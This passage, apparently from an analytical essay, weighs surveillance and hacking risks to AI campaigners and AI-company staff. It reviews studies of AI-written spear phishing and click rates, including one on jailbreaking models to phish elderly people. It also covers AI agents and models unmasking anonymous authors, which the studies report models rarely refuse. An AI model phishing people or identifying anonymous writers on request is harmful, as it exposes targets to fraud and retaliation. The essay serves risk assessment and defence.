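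Robert is probably right about most of the site's users. But a footnote to his broader advice excludes people with access to sensitive corporate secrets, including employees of AI companies and of organizations that test their models. A spy interested in one of them would have no reason to publish anything. Ten years of a researcher's private messages could show what she works on, whom she trusts and what she is ashamed of, and she might never learn that someone had read them.

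*An opinionated guide to privacy despite authoritarianism* takes a middle position and rates the danger from government surveillance person by person. It rates a citizen who doesn't support President Trump at medium risk, and immigrants, opposition politicians and journalists who criticize the government at high risk. The ratings are one writer's judgment, but sorting people by what they know and whom they annoy is more useful than asking whether a whole community is a target.

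### Has AI made phishing cheaper?

The forum writers' claim about cost has the best evidence behind it. In 2024, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested phishing on 101 people, mostly recruited around universities. The volunteers expected targeted marketing emails. The researchers split them at random into four groups of about 25:

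- 12% clicked the link in an ordinary phishing email.
- 54% clicked in an email by human experts.
- 54% clicked in emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself.
- 56% clicked when a person helped the AI.

With 25 people in a group, the true rate behind a 54% result could easily be anywhere from 35% to 73%. The experts also sent one message to their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person, so the test could not show that AI writes as well as an expert who also tailors each message. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, published in a journal in June 2026, reports the same experiment and shouldn't count as a second result.

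Two of the same researchers, Heiding and Lermen, later sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California (*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, 2025). Twelve people, or 11%, clicked. The messages were simple, such as an offer of free coffee, and the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails.

The best experiment so far, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), is much larger. It tested 7,741 employees of a German university as part of the university's security training. A program searched the web for each person's email address and read the first five results. AI models running on the researchers' own computers then wrote a profile of the person and an email tailored to it. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 personalized emails by hand from the same kind of information.

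| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalized by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalized by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

(The 10.0% is a share of the 3,310 emails sent. As a share of those delivered it is 10.4%.)

Personalizing the emails with AI raised the click rate about two and a half times, though a human expert still did far better. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by the institute where two of the researchers work, notes that criminals might do better than the study's AI did, because the staff had received a warning and some training first, and the models were fairly weak. Criminals might also do worse, because the university told its spam filter to let every message through, which the summary doesn't mention. Even after clicking, the victim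 still has to type in a password.

The cost matters more than the click rate. Each AI email cost about $0.03. The human author spent seven minutes on each email, which comes to $3.50 at an assumed wage of $30 an hour. The cost per person who clicked was therefore about $0.30 for the AI emails and more than $14 for the human-written ones.

Cheap personalization matters for people on whom attackers would not previously have spent even seven minutes. Someone with a list of ten members from each of the 843 local groups that Data Center Watch counted could now send them all a personalized email for about $250. A spy who wants to fool ten particular experts won't care about saving $35. The hackers who posed as Lynne Parker could spend days on each target, and for them a human writer may still be worth the money.

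Czybik and colleagues also found that the employees with the most information about them online were only about half as likely to click as the rest, which is mildly reassuring for well-known campaigners. The AI seems to have made poor use of long profiles, often reusing less of their detail, and better models may not have that problem.

Some hackers, including those who impersonated Parker, begin with a harmless message and wait for a reply. AI may be good at this too. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment on romance scams in which people chatted with either a human or an AI pretending to be human. When the chat partner then made a request, 46% of people complied with the AI but only 18% with the human. The result may not hold for more suspicious targets, such as an export-control lawyer.

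No experiment has tried these methods on campaigners or AI company employees without their knowledge, and none is likely to. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) explains that testing such emails on the people they target raises serious ethical concerns, so its authors asked volunteers how suspicious the messages looked.

### Finding out who wrote an anonymous post

AI can also identify people who write without giving their names, which matters most to employees who want to criticize their company in private.

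In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the names and links, then had the agent search the web to work out who each person was. It got 226 right and 25 wrong, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers say the agent used clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, so the main change is the cost. They also acknowledge that people who link to their own LinkedIn page are easier to find than people who are trying to hide.

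Newer models can sometimes identify an anonymous author without searching. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a single text and asked who wrote it. The model named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, none of which had ever been public, and gave the right username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users.

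AI companies hire people like the researchers who review papers for that conference. An employee who has published a lot and then posts an unsigned complaint about her employer can no longer rely on anonymity, because a colleague could paste the post into a chatbot and ask who wrote it. Desai and colleagues found that models rarely refuse such requests, and that having an AI rewrite the text only partly hides the writer's identity.

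People who have written little in public are much safer from being identified by a model. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right person less than 2% of the time when it labelled the author as completely unknown. A resident whose only public post is a complaint about her electricity bill has given a model almost nothing to identify her by.

Wrong identifications may do as much harm as correct ones. In the Hacker News test, one in ten names the agent gave was wrong. A security team that trusted such a tool would eventually accuse an employee who had written nothing.

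### More attacks, but familiar ones

Criminals have already started to use cheaper tools. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The agency said these were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not a new type of attack, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

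This supports Robert's view that indiscriminate crime is the more likely danger. It also means the remedies are routine and inexpensive. Trainers at the Freedom of the Press Foundation, which helps journalists protect themselves, say AI lets attackers work faster but the defenses people should use "haven't changed".

The NCSC thinks some people face a special risk. Its leaflet *Cyber security high risk individuals* says that people with access to certain sensitive information may interest foreign states, and gives activists and academics as examples. Joint guidance from the FBI and allied agencies says that state-sponsored hackers "often" target nonprofits, think tanks and other civil society organizations. Neither document gives a figure. The joint guidance is mainly about governments that pursue human rights defenders and dissidents, and few AI campaigners have made enemies of such governments.

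### What anyone has counted

No published survey appears to ask AI campaigners whether anyone has threatened or hacked them. The closest evidence comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that trains activists in security. EFF says grassroots organizers most often ask about people publishing their private details, monitoring of their social media, and infiltrators in their group chats. These questions show what worries activists of every kind who ask for help, rather than how often AI campaigners are targeted.

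People who speak publicly on a heated subject can face high rates of threats. In 2021 the journal Nature surveyed 321 scientists who had talked to the media about COVID-19, and 15% said they had received death threats. The true share was probably lower, because scientists who had bad experiences had more reason to respond. AI policy is a less heated subject than vaccines, at least for now.

Spyware warnings don't help us estimate the risk either. Apple says it has warned users in more than 150 countries that it thinks government-grade spyware has targeted them, but it doesn't publish how many people it has warned. In January 2025 WhatsApp said that spyware from the company Paragon had targeted about 90 users, including journalists and activists. Neither company says whether any of these people worked on AI.

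The tallies of threats against AI companies have a different weakness, which is that they depend on what the companies choose to report. Anthropic's count of reports to San Francisco police, for example, would rise if the company lowered its threshold for reporting, even if it received no more threats than before.

### Why the known cases mislead

Publicity makes some dangers look more common than they are. An attack on Sam Altman's house is reported worldwide, and so is almost any threat against OpenAI. Campaigners also have reason to publicize what happens to them, as the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed did. The public therefore hears about a large share of the violence and legal pressure, but very little about the many campaigners and employees to whom nothing happens.

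Secrecy has the opposite effect, and it mostly hides hacking and espionage. Even victims who notice a break-in may keep quiet, as OpenAI did in 2023. An engineer who turned down a foreign recruiter has no reason to tell a journalist.

Figures from companies that sell security need checking too. Czybik and colleagues quote Barracuda Networks as saying that personalized phishing makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. For both numbers to be right, a personalized email would have to be at least 1,900 times as likely to lead to a breach as an ordinary one. In the university experiment, the best personalized emails got about six times as many clicks. Real attackers choose more valuable victims and follow up more carefully, which could explain part of the gap, but the 66% figure is still too doubtful to base a security budget on.

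### A worked example

Any estimate of how likely targeting is depends heavily on the number of unknown cases. To illustrate this, we can round Proofpoint's count of the AI policy experts whom TA419 tried to phish up to ten, and assume there are 2,000 such experts in the United States, a figure chosen only for the example.

| Share of targets that became known | Implied number of targets | Share of 2,000 experts |
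|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 0.5% |
| One in 2 | 20 | 1% |
| One in 10 | 100 | 5% |
| One in 50 | 500 | 25% |

The same evidence is consistent with estimates from one expert in 200 to one in four. Between 1% and 5% a year seems most plausible. Proofpoint must have missed some targets, so the lowest estimate is probably too low. But 500 fake invitations would have been hard to keep quiet, because the experts know each other and compare notes, as Alex Engler did.

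The choice of population matters just as much. If the hackers care only about the 200 experts who know most about export controls, every percentage in the table is ten times higher. The last row, which assumes the hackers kept 49 out of 50 targets secret, would then be 250%, so that assumption can't be true for a group this small.

These are attempts, and most fail. If between 10% and 24% of targets click, as in the university experiment, between one expert in 1,000 and about one in 80 would click on a spy's link in a year. Fewer would lose an account.

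This method doesn't work for the hacking of campaigners because there are no known cases to multiply, but that absence still limits how many secret operations are likely. If, as before, one in five hacking operations becomes public within two years, five separate operations against AI campaigners in that time would have about a one-in-three chance of all staying secret. For 13 operations, the chance falls to about 5%. The lack of known cases is therefore good evidence against dozens of operations but poor evidence against a handful.

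Campaign groups could get better evidence than this for very little money. If a security laboratory checked the inboxes and phones of 300 randomly chosen campaigners, using methods that would detect any targeted attack, and found none, the share of all campaigners who had faced one would very probably be below 1%.
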